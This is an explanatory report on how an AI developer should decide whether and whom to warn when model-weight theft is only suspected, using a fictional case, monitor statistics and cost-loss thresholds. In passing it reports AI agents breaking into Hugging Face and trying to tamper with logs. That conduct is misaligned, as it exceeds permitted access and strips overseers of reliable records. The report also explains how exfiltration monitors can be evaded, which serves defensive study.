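# When to warn defenders that AI model weights may have been stolen

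## What a developer must decide when weight theft is only suspected

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, they determine what the model produces for a given input. Most leading developers keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and let customers send requests through an interface. Anyone with a full copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere without the developer's permission or knowledge. Security specialists use the term "exfiltration" for the unauthorised copying of weights or any other data out of an organisation's systems.

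A developer may find signs that its model weights were stolen without being able to prove it. Defenders, the people who would have to protect others against a stolen model, would often want to know early because some of their precautions take weeks. But they would stop listening to a developer that reported every odd log entry. The developer therefore has to decide how much evidence justifies a warning and how to convey its uncertainty in the warning.

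Weather forecasters, intelligence agencies and the legislators who write data-breach laws have long dealt with versions of this problem. AI developers have less experience to draw on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The nearest precedents are leaks. The American research organisation RAND (2024) knew of one leading model, or two on a looser count, that had leaked irretrievably, and cited press reports about language models from Meta and Mistral.

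### What a thief gains

Weights attract thieves because they are the product of all the computing power, training data and algorithmic refinements that went into a model, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading one. RAND found that a thief needs only two other things to use them. One is enough computing power to run the model, which RAND priced in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The other is the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, and the thief may be able to work that out from the weights themselves.

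*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) observes that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and skill, which concentrates the danger among well-resourced actors. The paper is about models whose developers publish the weights on purpose. After a theft, these requirements offer limited protection, because a group able to break into a leading developer probably owns the hardware or can rent it, and a less able thief can sell the files or post them online.

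A developer can't take back stolen weights, because the thief's copy is on a machine the developer can't reach and can be duplicated again. Takedowns of published models achieve little. Hosting sites can delete the files, which puts off casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded them can keep or repost them. After a theft, the developer may not even know whom to ask for a takedown. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) works through a scenario in which a foreign state steals a powerful model, probably with an insider's help. By then the US government has few options left and may have to coordinate with every actor that holds the weights. The paper sensibly recommends putting most of the effort into prevention, but once the weights are gone, the useful work is with the likely targets, who can still make themselves harder to attack.

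The model's safeguards don't protect the copy for long either. Some are separate programs on the developer's servers that inspect requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A thief doesn't run those. Others come from training the model to refuse, which a thief can undo by fine-tuning, or continuing the training on examples the thief chooses. The literature review in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for under $200 of computing, and that Yang and colleagues broke models' safety training with roughly a hundred examples. Researchers have since tried to build models that resist tampering, with modest results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which the best methods for making a model unlearn dangerous material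 withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

### Theft, interface misuse and distillation

Officials and reporters also call it stealing when the weights never leave the developer's servers. A person who queries a model with a stolen password or a false identity gets only the model's answers. The developer can still read the requests, close the account and tighten the filters, so RAND treats the misuse of interfaces as a separate problem from weight security.

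In distillation, a company sends a stronger model a great many requests and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese AI companies of doing this through millions of requests to American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic had already attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three of the six. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. The US agencies accept that the technique is legitimate but object to the misuse of accounts, the use of proxies and the evasion of controls.

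Distillation can also put a capable model with weak safeguards into other hands. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios made this point in April 2026 and said the resulting models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. But a distilled model is a different model that the developer doesn't have, so the developer would have to guess at its abilities when warning defenders. After a weight theft, the developer still has the identical model, so it can test what the thief could do with it, including after fine-tuning, and tell defenders which attacks to prepare for.

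*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) studies an attack in which a compromised server smuggles data out inside ordinary answers. At each step a language model has several plausible next words, and the attacker chooses among them to encode hidden bits. From outside, the answers look like normal customer traffic, but they can carry the model's weights.

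### What defenders could do with a warning

Software vendors could search their own products for flaws before the thief does, ideally with the same model, and release fixes. Infrastructure operators, such as water and power companies, could install fixes sooner than planned. Organisations are often slow to do this. According to figures from Verizon's annual breach report, cited in a CyberScoop article on a June 2026 CISA directive, organisations in 2025 fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited, and the median time for a full fix was 43 days.

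Government agencies could shorten patching deadlines. CISA's June directive requires US federal civilian agencies to patch certain flaws within three days, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. The criteria include whether the vulnerable system faces the public internet and whether attackers can automate the attack. CISA's Chris Butera described the directive as a first step against the abilities of new AI models, in KSL's *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*. The directive wasn't a response to a theft, but an agency that learned of one could issue a similar order for the flaws the stolen model exploits best.

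Firms that make DNA to order could screen more strictly by comparing requested sequences with those of dangerous organisms and by checking who the customer is. *AI Emergency Preparedness* raises the possibility that a model could help someone design a pathogen whose sequence differs from every known weapon. A comparison with known sequences would probably miss such a pathogen, which makes the customer check more important.

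The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that little concrete evidence exists on whether these measures work against AI-related threats, so how much they would help is uncertain. They also do harm if no theft occurred, because hurried patches break systems and stricter screening delays legitimate research.

### The possible outcomes

A developer either warns or stays silent, and the theft either happened or didn't. That gives four outcomes.

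| | The developer warns | The developer stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights stolen** | Correct warning | Missed theft |
| **Weights not stolen** | False alarm | Correct silence |

A false alarm wastes defenders' effort and makes them slower to respond the next time, while a missed theft leaves them facing a model they don't know has been stolen. People outside the company never hear about the cases where it was right to stay silent, but these are presumably the most common of the four outcomes, since most odd events on a large computer system have ordinary causes.

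The table leaves out time, so it doesn't distinguish a late warning from a prompt one. Suppose a water company needs 43 days to fix a serious flaw, and the developer investigates for 40 days before telling anyone. The warning is true, so the table counts it as correct, even though the company could have nearly finished the fix by then if it had been warned at the start. Each further day of investigation lowers the chance of a false alarm but adds to the damage if the theft was real. Forecasters have a formula for weighing these risks, but it requires estimates of the harm from a false alarm and the harm from delay.

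### From anomaly to confirmed theft

An investigation usually begins with an anomaly, such as a server sending out more data than normal or a monitor tripping. A fault could explain this as well as a theft could. The anomaly becomes a suspicion once another fact, such as a login that no one can account for, makes theft one of the serious explanations. Reasonable belief is a legal standard that requires stronger evidence. The known facts must be enough for a sensible person to think the theft occurred, even without proof. Confirmation requires direct evidence that a copy exists outside the company, for example a complete record of the transfer or the weights themselves on someone else's machine.

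Many investigations could stall before that point. Copying data leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. The logs may have expired, or the intruder may have altered them. If the outgoing traffic was encrypted, investigators can see its volume but not its content. Weights also aren't always kept in one well-monitored place. Thiergart (2025) noted in *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centres, that developers sometimes still stored them on researchers' laptops. The best proof would be the stolen copy, but a thief who uses the model in private never has to reveal it. Even if a suspiciously similar rival model appears a year later, distillation may explain the similarity.

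Better monitoring doesn't remove the uncertainty. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues detect smuggled data by replaying prompts on a trusted server and looking for answers that differ from those the customer received. But small numerical differences between machines also produce mismatches, and even a well-founded alarm reveals only an unusual pattern in the answers, not which file left or who took it. A developer that waits for confirmation might therefore never warn anyone. If its logs are incomplete, it also can't prove that nothing was taken, so it can't count on ever having enough evidence to justify staying silent.

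### Whether to warn, whom to warn and what to say

Whether a developer should warn anyone about a suspected theft depends heavily on who would receive the warning. A confidential call to a government agency does little harm if the suspicion proves wrong, while a public statement can alarm customers and prompt an intruder to erase the remaining evidence. Evidence that justifies the call can therefore be far too weak to justify a public statement.

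*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) in effect justifies a low threshold for reporting by limiting who receives the reports. It proposes that a developer write a "national security case", a set of claims about why its system is safe, before releasing the system. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. If the case claimed that the weights were secure, a credible suspicion of theft would presumably qualify. A fair number of false alarms is tolerable when only one agency receives them.

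The developer also has to choose a recipient who can pass the warning on. *AI Emergency Preparedness* describes a government staffer who receives an alarming report about an AI system and has no idea whom to pass it to. Established channels can be quick. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) carried the joint advisory on distillation to American water utilities two days after its release on 8 September 2026, under a label that allows unrestricted sharing. But the advisory was a finished public document. Before a tentative, confidential notice could reach utilities, someone in government would have to decide that they should see it.

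An agency's analysts need the technical evidence, while a DNA manufacturer needs to know which kind of order to look out for and for how long. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a tentative proposal posted on an online forum in August 2026, suggests dividing the information by function in this way. The developer's first report would keep observations apart from inferences, rank the competing explanations and list the missing evidence. Technical experts would then diagnose the incident, and accountable officials would decide what to do. One reason to separate these roles is that the developer has the fastest access to the evidence but also strong commercial reasons to settle on a convenient explanation.

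### An invented incident

Larkfield is a fictional AI developer. Early on a Monday, a replay monitor raises an alert on one of the servers that run Larkfield's strongest model because too many of the server's answers over the weekend differed from those of the trusted server. Engineers disconnect the server and save its logs. They soon find a possible harmless cause in a software update from the previous Thursday, since updates can change the normal rate of mismatches. For two days, they have little evidence that the alert is more than an anomaly.

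On Wednesday afternoon, the security team checks recent logins and finds that someone used an engineer's credential on Saturday night, while the engineer was on a long flight without internet access. The credential opens both the server that raised the alert and the machines that store the weights. The storage logs record the login and then have a six-hour gap. No one has seen a copy of the model outside the company. An outside forensic firm can report in three weeks. Larkfield's lawyers would like to wait for that report, but its head of security wants to call CISA that evening.

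## What an exfiltration alarm shows

Larkfield's first sign of trouble was an alert from a replay monitor. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues published a design for one in October 2026, with enough detail to work out how much an alert should worry a developer. Their monitor combines the evidence from many replayed answers instead of judging each mismatch alone.

### Why honest servers produce mismatches

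A language model scores every possible next token, which is a word or part of one, then picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. The software generates the random numbers for this choice from a starting value called a seed. A second machine with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick the same token, and any mismatch would need explaining.

In practice, uncompromised machines often produce different outputs from the same model and input. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the number of requests a chip is handling at once, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) identifies as the most common source of this noise. The effect on the scores is tiny, but when the top two tokens have almost the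 same score, a rounding difference can change which one the machine outputs.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues measured the noise on four openly available models with between 3 billion and 32 billion weights. On servers that nobody had tampered with, only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed from the replay. But an answer can run to hundreds of tokens, so an alarm that went off at every mismatch would be useless. It would have flagged 41.2% of complete responses from the least noisy model and 87.2% from the noisiest.

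The size of the winning token's lead is more informative. Noise changed the winner roughly 10% to 40% of the time, depending on the model, when the top two tokens were nearly tied, but less than 0.1% of the time when one token was far ahead. The monitor therefore keeps seven tallies. One counts every response with a mismatch. The other six count only responses with a mismatch where the lead exceeded a set margin, and each successive tally uses a larger margin.

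### The alarm rule

The monitor first needs an estimate of how often an honest server adds to each tally. The researchers measured this rate on 125 responses per model, after using another 125 to choose the margins. A sample that small can understate the true rate by chance, so they used a cautious upper estimate.

For each tally, the evidence starts at 1. After every response, the monitor multiplies it by

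1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the response contained the relevant kind of mismatch and 0 if it didn't, and q is the upper estimate of how often that happens on an honest server. The monitor sets λ, its stake on the response, using only earlier responses. λ is zero while their estimated mismatch rate is no higher than q, and it rises with the excess over q, up to 0.5/q.

Suppose q is 10% and λ is at its limit of 5. A response with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and a response without one halves it. On an honest server, where one response in ten has a mismatch, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. If a leak raised the share of mismatches to half, the average multiplier would be 3, and the evidence would grow quickly.

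The alarm goes off when the average of the seven evidence values reaches 200. That threshold relies on a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939. A gambler who starts with one dollar, plays only fair games and never borrows has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever holding 200 dollars. In the same way, the evidence on an honest server has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 200. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the chance that the calibration sample misled them about the normal rates, which limits the total chance of any false alarm to 1%. A conventional test with a 1% error rate, repeated after every response, would produce a false alarm about once in a hundred responses.

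The 1% limit holds only if normal traffic stays like the calibration traffic, which requires the same mix of customer prompts and the same model, hardware and software. The server must also have been uncompromised during calibration, since the monitor would otherwise treat an existing leak as normal. Larkfield changed its software on the Thursday before the alert. Unless it recalibrated the monitor afterwards, the 1% limit no longer applies, and the false-alarm rate for that weekend is unknown. The engineers can test this by installing the same update on a clean machine and measuring how many mismatches it causes.

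### How the monitor performed

For each model and type of leak, the researchers built 1,000 streams of 250 responses by drawing repeatedly from 250 recorded responses, and they did the same with honest responses. The monitor raised no false alarms on the honest streams. With the honest responses in their recorded order, the evidence never rose above about 1.2, far below the threshold of 200. This is encouraging, but 1,000 streams drawn from the same 250 responses are much weaker evidence than data from 1,000 separate servers would be. They also can't show what happens when customers' habits change over several months.

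Detection depended on how much the attacker knew. Against an attacker who couldn't predict the replay's results, the monitor raised an alarm on every stream for all four models, typically after 6 to 14 responses. A better-informed attacker, tested at three leak speeds, was harder to catch. For one model, the monitor caught every stream at the two faster speeds but only 5.6% at the slowest. For two others, it caught almost nothing at any speed, because their servers produced so many mismatches even without a leak that the leak barely stood out. A longer run might have exposed some of these leaks, but the lack of an alarm within 250 responses was poor evidence that nothing was leaking.

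The monitor improves on a rule from Rinberg and colleagues that classifies each token as safe, suspicious or dangerous. They left operators to decide how many bad tokens should trigger an investigation. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the simplest policy, raising the alarm at the first dangerous token. The alarm went off on 98.4% of honest streams for one model and on all of them for the other three. It also went off on most of the streams from the better-informed attacker, but a developer would learn nothing from an alarm that is at least as common on honest servers. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier work, which never proposed this policy, but it shows that treating each odd token as an incident led to false alarms on nearly every honest stream in these tests.

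Rinberg and colleagues were mainly trying to slow a thief down. They estimate that checking tokens could increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model through a server's answers from about a day to more than 200 days. If a thief kept to that pace, about 15% of the weights would be gone after a month, and an alarm then would still let the developer protect the rest. They acknowledge that their checks will also flag ordinary software bugs. The estimate covers only theft through the model's answers, and the monitor would not detect someone who copied the files from a storage machine, the kind of theft Larkfield fears.

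### From an alarm to a probability

A 1% false-alarm rate means there is a 1% chance of an alarm if no theft is happening. A developer deciding whether to warn defenders needs the chance of theft given an alarm, which is not necessarily 99% because it also depends on the base rate, or how often theft occurs in comparable situations.

Suppose thieves steal weights through 1 in every 1,000 comparable servers during monitoring, and the monitor detects 90% of these thefts and raises false alarms on 1% of servers with no theft. The 90% is only an illustration, since detection in the tests ranged from 0% to 100%. Among 100,000 servers, the monitor would catch 90 of the 100 thefts and raise false alarms on 999 of the other 99,900 servers. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms would be real, so an alarm would mean about an 8% chance of theft, even though the monitor is quite accurate.

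The same calculation is easier to extend using odds. Before the alarm, the odds of theft are 1 to 999. The alarm is 90 times as likely with a theft (90%) as without one (1%), so it multiplies the odds by 90. The new odds are 90 to 999, a probability of about 8%, as before.

Larkfield's second piece of evidence is the login with the absent engineer's credential. Suppose such a login is ten times as likely if there was a theft as if there wasn't. The odds of theft then rise to 900 to 999, or a probability of about 47%. Whether 8% or 47% is enough for a warning depends on how harmful a false warning would be compared with failing to warn about a real theft.

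The factor of ten applies in full only if the two pieces of evidence are independent when no theft has taken place, meaning that a false alert doesn't make a misused credential any more likely. This is doubtful at Larkfield, because an intruder who wanted customer records or free computing power could have used the credential and also altered the server's software, which might have tripped the monitor without any weights leaving. If that possibility cuts the factor from ten to three, the chance of theft falls from 47% to 21%.

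The software update could matter even more. If it raised the monitor's false-alarm rate from 1% to 20%, the alert would multiply the odds of theft by only 4.5. The chance would then be about 0.4% after the alert and 4% after the login, if the login multiplied the odds by the full factor of ten. Testing the update on a clean machine may take a few hours and could change Larkfield's answer more than weeks of further investigation.

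### How much depends on the base rate

Nobody knows the base rate (the chance of theft before any evidence arrives) well, so the table varies only that rate and keeps the original assumptions about the monitor and the credential.

| Chance of theft before the alarm | After the alarm | After the alarm and the misused credential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% |
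| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |

Two experts could agree on every fact about Larkfield and still disagree about whether theft is a remote possibility or close to certain. The public record doesn't settle the matter. No theft of a leading model's weights had been confirmed by the end of 2025, which might suggest a low base rate, but a quiet, successful theft wouldn't be in the record. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, told The Washington Times (2024) that American AI work was being "stolen on a routine basis", but his claim covers AI work in general, and the article gives no count of stolen weights.

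Forecasts about individual incidents don't help much either. In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. In *Will the Hugging Face incident swarm be confirmed*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance that investigators would confirm before 2027 that OpenAI weights were stolen in the incident. Their estimate of the chance that a theft occurred could be higher, since a theft might not be confirmed by then. The forecast is also for a known break-in, so a developer can't use it as the starting point for an ordinary server.

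A developer who doesn't know the exact base rate of theft can still work out how high it must be for theft to be more likely than not. The alarm and the credential together multiply the odds by 900, so the base rate must be above about 1 in 900. With the alarm alone, it must be above about 1 in 90. A security team may find it easier to judge whether the base rate is above such a threshold than to name an exact figure. The rate should be higher for a famous model that foreign intelligence services want than for a small model whose weights are already public.

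### Traffic, access records and missing logs

Weights are large files, so outgoing traffic is an obvious place to look for theft. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A thief must move the files slowly or risk having security systems block the transfer. Backups and moves between data centres can also involve whole models, so unusual volume isn't proof of theft. The destination and any record of an approved transfer help to distinguish legitimate transfers from theft.

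A low volume of outbound data can be better evidence than a high volume. If less data left a machine than the smallest usable copy of the model takes up, no complete copy left by that route during that time. Suppose Larkfield's model takes up one terabyte. Sending it out during the six-hour gap in the storage logs would require a steady 370 megabits per second. The company may still be able to check this, because network equipment often keeps its own records. A low reading wouldn't rule out a compressed copy, a theft spread over several visits or someone walking out with a drive.

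Access logs record which accounts reached the weights and when. They are more useful if access requires a second person's approval, as it does at Anthropic, because investigators can then check for a matching approval and question the approver. A login shows only that someone used an account, so another organisation's records can add a great deal. For example, OpenAI's technical report on the July incident says the company first saw unusual account activity on its own systems, and linked it to the Hugging Face break-in only after both companies, investigating separately, found the same stolen credentials.

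Missing logs are harder to interpret. Intruders delete records, but disks also fill up and logging software crashes. A gap is stronger evidence of tampering if the logs rarely fail on their own. If Larkfield's storage logs have a long gap about once a month, the chance of an unrelated gap beginning in the same hour as the suspicious login is about 1 in 700. A gap that began in that hour would therefore be a strong reason to suspect interference. But an intruder with no interest in the weights might delete the logs too, so the gap is better evidence of a break-in than of stolen weights.

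The surviving records may also be unreliable. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that AI agents in the July incident tried to tamper with logs. Rinberg and colleagues assume for their monitor that the developer keeps logs that the server can only add to, and that any alteration would leave traces. Without such logs, finding no suspicious entries is weak evidence that nothing was stolen. Some companies have no logs left to examine, as Microsoft found when it investigated the theft of a signing key in 2023.

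### Testing a suspect model

If a suspicious model turns up elsewhere, the developer can test whether it descends from the stolen weights. The most direct tests compare the two models' weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that pairs up the most similar internal units in the two models and measures how closely their positions match. A model's units have no natural order, so if two models were trained from different random starting values, similar units would share positions only by chance. A copy keeps the original arrangement even after a lot of further training.

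The test identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models. It still worked on a model whose makers had trained it on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the original amount. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B. A thief could defeat this version by shuffling the model's units, so Zhu and colleagues built another that realigns them first, but it lacks the same mathematical guarantee against false positives.

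Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent because it starts from its own random values. Distillation therefore can't explain a positive result from their test, which points to copied weights. To run the test, the developer needs the suspect model's weights. It can get them if the thief posts the files online or the police seize a server, but not if the thief keeps the model private.

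A developer that can only send questions to the suspect model can still test whether it is connected to the developer's own model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the tendency of models to memorize recent training examples better than early ones. The developer knows the random order in which its own model was trained on the examples. If the suspect model assigns higher probability to the later examples than to the earlier ones, it probably has some connection to that training run, because an unrelated model would show this pattern only by chance.

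The researchers tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models. In all but six cases, the chance of an unrelated model showing so strong a pattern was on the order of 1 in 100 million or less. Such a result would outweigh any base rate in the table. It's less clear that the test could tell theft from distillation, because it checks for any dependence on the original training run, and a model distilled from another's answers depends on that run to some degree. Another version of the test needs only text written by the suspect model. It can work with a few hundred tokens, but only if the developer repeats the last part of its own training run several times with the examples in a different order.

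Simply comparing models' answers is much less reliable. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that two models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) allows for such coincidences by checking whether the suspect matches the developer's model more often than unrelated control models do, so the result depends heavily on the choice of controls.

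Developers can also plant a hidden mark, or fingerprint, in the model, but this only works if they do it before the theft. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), the mark survived compression and, in most cases, further training. No test of a suspect model is likely to help with an early warning, because there is nothing to test until the model appears.

### When no lookalike appears

The absence of a suspicious model doesn't rule out theft, because a thief might use the stolen model in private. An intelligence service might want it for hacking, or a company might want to speed up its own work. Edouard Harris told The Washington Times about a security official at a leading AI lab who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own. The story is second-hand, but Larkfield's lawyers could easily make the same argument.

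By the same arithmetic, the absence of a recognisable model is weak evidence against theft. Suppose only 5% of thieves would reveal one within a year. Then none would appear in the year after 95% of real thefts, and a year without one would lower Larkfield's estimate of the probability of theft from 47% to 46%.

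## Tornado warnings and the cost of errors

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey study of the American Southeast. Forecasters accept so many because a tornado that arrives without warning can kill people who would have had time to take shelter with one. They also have a formula for how much evidence justifies a warning, and decades of data on how people respond after false alarms.

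### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a fruit grower can protect an orchard from frost by running heaters overnight. The heaters cost C whether or not the frost comes. Without them, a frost destroys fruit worth L. If p is the probability of frost, going without heaters costs pL on average, so the grower should run them when pL is greater than C, which means when

p > C/L

Meteorologists call C/L the cost-loss ratio. Anders Ångström used this kind of reasoning in 1922, and J. C. Thompson developed it in a 1952 paper.

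In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, answering the boy's call costs $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, ignoring a real wolf costs $600. The boy should therefore call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If he called when the chance was just over 10%, nearly nine calls in ten would be false, but the village would still be better off than if he had kept quiet. A high share of false alarms therefore does not prove that a forecaster warns too readily.

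Under this rule, a probability is also more useful than a yes or no, because a forecaster who predicts only "frost" or "no frost" has to pick one threshold for everybody. If the forecast is a 20% chance of frost, a grower with cheap heaters can run them and a grower with expensive ones can leave them off. Allan Murphy showed in 1977 that reliable probabilities are worth more than yes-or-no forecasts whatever the user's cost-loss ratio.

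Following the rule gives the lowest average cost over many decisions, but a run of losses can still ruin a business with little capital. *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (Carter, 1972) describes a more cautious strategy for such businesses, in which they take precautions more often than the rule recommends. The same reasoning supports a lower threshold for warning about weight theft if a single missed theft could be catastrophic.

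### Thresholds for a notice

An AI developer that sends a notice doesn't take most of the precautions itself, so it helps to rewrite the rule. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, including the effort defenders waste. Let D be the loss that a warning would avert if the theft were real, after subtracting the cost of the precautions. A warning then gains D with probability p and loses F with probability 1 − p. It is better than silence when pD is greater than (1 − p)F, or

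p > F/(F + D)

This is the grower's rule in different symbols. F corresponds to C, and D corresponds to L − C, so F + D equals L.

The threshold for sending a warning depends heavily on who receives it. Suppose, for illustration, that a false confidential notice to CISA would cost $1 million, mostly in analysts' time, and a true one would avert $200 million of damage. Larkfield should send a notice if the chance of theft is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. A public alert would reach more defenders and might avert $300 million. But a false one could cost $150 million in hurried patches, interrupted services and lost business, so its threshold is 150/450, or about 33%.

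Based on Larkfield's evidence, the calculated chance of theft was 8% after the monitor's alert and 47% after the misused credential. The table shows the expected gain from each kind of warning compared with sending none.

| Chance of theft | Confidential notice | Public alert |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Gain of $15 million | Loss of $114 million |
| 47% | Gain of $93 million | Gain of $62 million |

Compared with silence, an 8% suspicion justifies the confidential notice but not the public alert, and a 47% suspicion justifies either. But the public alert should also be compared with the confidential notice alone. If CISA's confidential work would already avert $200 million in harm, going public as well would avert only another $100 million and add $149 million to the cost of a false alarm. Larkfield should then add the public alert only if its suspicion is above 60%.

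The low threshold for a confidential notice also makes the dispute about base rates matter much less. For the base rates considered earlier, the chance of theft given the alarm alone ranged from 0.9% to 91%. Even the lowest figure is above the 0.5% threshold, so experts at both extremes should support calling CISA, though they would still disagree about a public alert.

The figures for F and D are guesses, and the developer has an incentive to skew them, because a warning would mostly prevent damage to other people while much of the embarrassment would fall on Larkfield. If the company counted only $2 million of the $200 million as its own loss, its threshold for the confidential notice would rise from 0.5% to 33%. Its lawyers could therefore apply the formula correctly for the company and still recommend silence when it would be bad for everyone else.

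### The value of waiting

So far the choice has been between warning now and never warning, but Larkfield can also wait a day and see whether the evidence changes.

Let r be the chance that another day's work clears up a false suspicion, and let d be the share of the warning's benefit that defenders lose through a day's delay. For a warning that would otherwise go out immediately, waiting is worthwhile if

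(1 − p) × r × F > p × d × D

The left side is the expected benefit of avoiding false alarms, and the right side is the expected loss of defence. For simplicity, the formula leaves out the chance that the extra work wrongly rules out a real theft.

On Monday, Larkfield could test the software update on a clean machine. Suppose the test takes a day and would clear up half of all false suspicions, and that defenders lose 2% of the warning's benefit for each day of delay, roughly one day's share of a 43-day patching period. With an 8% chance of theft, waiting would save $460,000 in expected false-alarm costs and reduce the expected benefit to defenders by $320,000. Larkfield should therefore run the test before calling CISA, although the advantage is small.

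By Wednesday evening, the chance of theft is 47%. Waiting another day like the last would save $265,000 and lose about $1.9 million, so the head of security is right to want to call at once. The lawyers' plan to wait three weeks for the forensic report looks much worse. Even if the report cleared up 90% of false suspicions, waiting for it would save less than $500,000 and cost defenders an expected $39 million.

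By contrast, Larkfield should hold back the public alert, even though 47% is well above the 33% threshold. At 47%, one more day of the same testing would save about $40 million in false-alarm costs and lose less than $3 million in defence.

Larkfield therefore does best with a graded notice that states how likely the theft is. The developer updates, upgrades or withdraws the notice as the evidence changes. Suppose the forensic report will settle the matter in three weeks, when a public alert would still provide 58% of its benefit. The expected gains at 47% are as follows.

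| Plan | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Never warn | $0 |
| Issue a public alert now | $62 million |
| Stay silent, then issue a public alert if the report confirms theft | $82 million |
| Notify CISA now, then issue a public alert if the report confirms theft | $121 million |

With these figures, the last of the four plans is best if the chance of theft is between about 1% and 78%. Below that range, even a confidential notice isn't worth the trouble before the report arrives. Above it, a false public alert is unlikely enough that waiting for the report would do more harm than alerting the public immediately. An inconclusive report would strengthen the case for the early notice, because a developer that waited would have lost three weeks and learned little.

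Tornado forecasters use a similar sequence. A tornado watch means conditions favour tornadoes, and a warning means someone has seen a tornado or radar suggests one. Simmons and Sutter, two economists who study tornado casualties, found in earlier work that warnings reduced deaths most when they came 10 to 15 minutes before the tornado. With longer lead times, more people died than with no warning at all, possibly because people decided the warning was false when no tornado appeared. An early notice of weight theft could lose its effect in the same way if the developer then said nothing for a month.

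### Evidence from tornado records and surveys

The formula treats F as a fixed sum, but a false alarm may also make people less willing to act next time, which psychologists call the cry wolf effect. Roulston and Smith worked out how this would change the best threshold. In their simplest model, forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, precautions cost almost nothing, and the share of people who respond equals the warning threshold. If forecasters warn at 30%, 30% of people respond.

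The ordinary rule would have forecasters warn at almost any probability because precautions are so cheap, but in this model hardly anyone would respond. Forecasters who warned only when certain would get a response from everyone but miss nearly every event. If w is the probability threshold for warning, the loss averted is proportional to w(1 − w²), which is greatest when w is 58%. The UK Met Office was using a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

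The benefit of a higher threshold depends on the kind of event. With a cost-loss ratio of 1%, raising the threshold to about 30% could cut expected costs by more than half if confident forecasts were common and people were only mildly put off by false alarms. If confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, the reduction would be under 5%, because forecasts would hardly ever reach the higher threshold. Suspected weight theft is probably closer to the second case. The cry wolf effect is built into the model, so the results can't show whether the effect exists.

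The most worrying evidence that it does comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by Simmons and Sutter (2009). They compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the local false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. (This differs from the monitor's false-alarm rate, which is the chance of an alarm when there is no theft.) After controlling for other factors, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

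Those effects are large. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and lead times had effects of about equal size, and concluded that the weather service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms. Better forecasts could reduce both false alarms and missed tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter attribute a 4% to 11% reduction in deaths to the fall in the national false-alarm ratio over the period.

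Lim and colleagues looked for the same effect in people's behavior and mostly did not find it. They surveyed about 4,160 adults in twelve southeastern states in the summer of 2016 and matched the answers to county warning records. The actual false-alarm ratio averaged about 87%, but respondents put it at 39% on average, and their estimates did not correlate with the records. A county's actual ratio also did not predict whether people reported taking protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report having acted.

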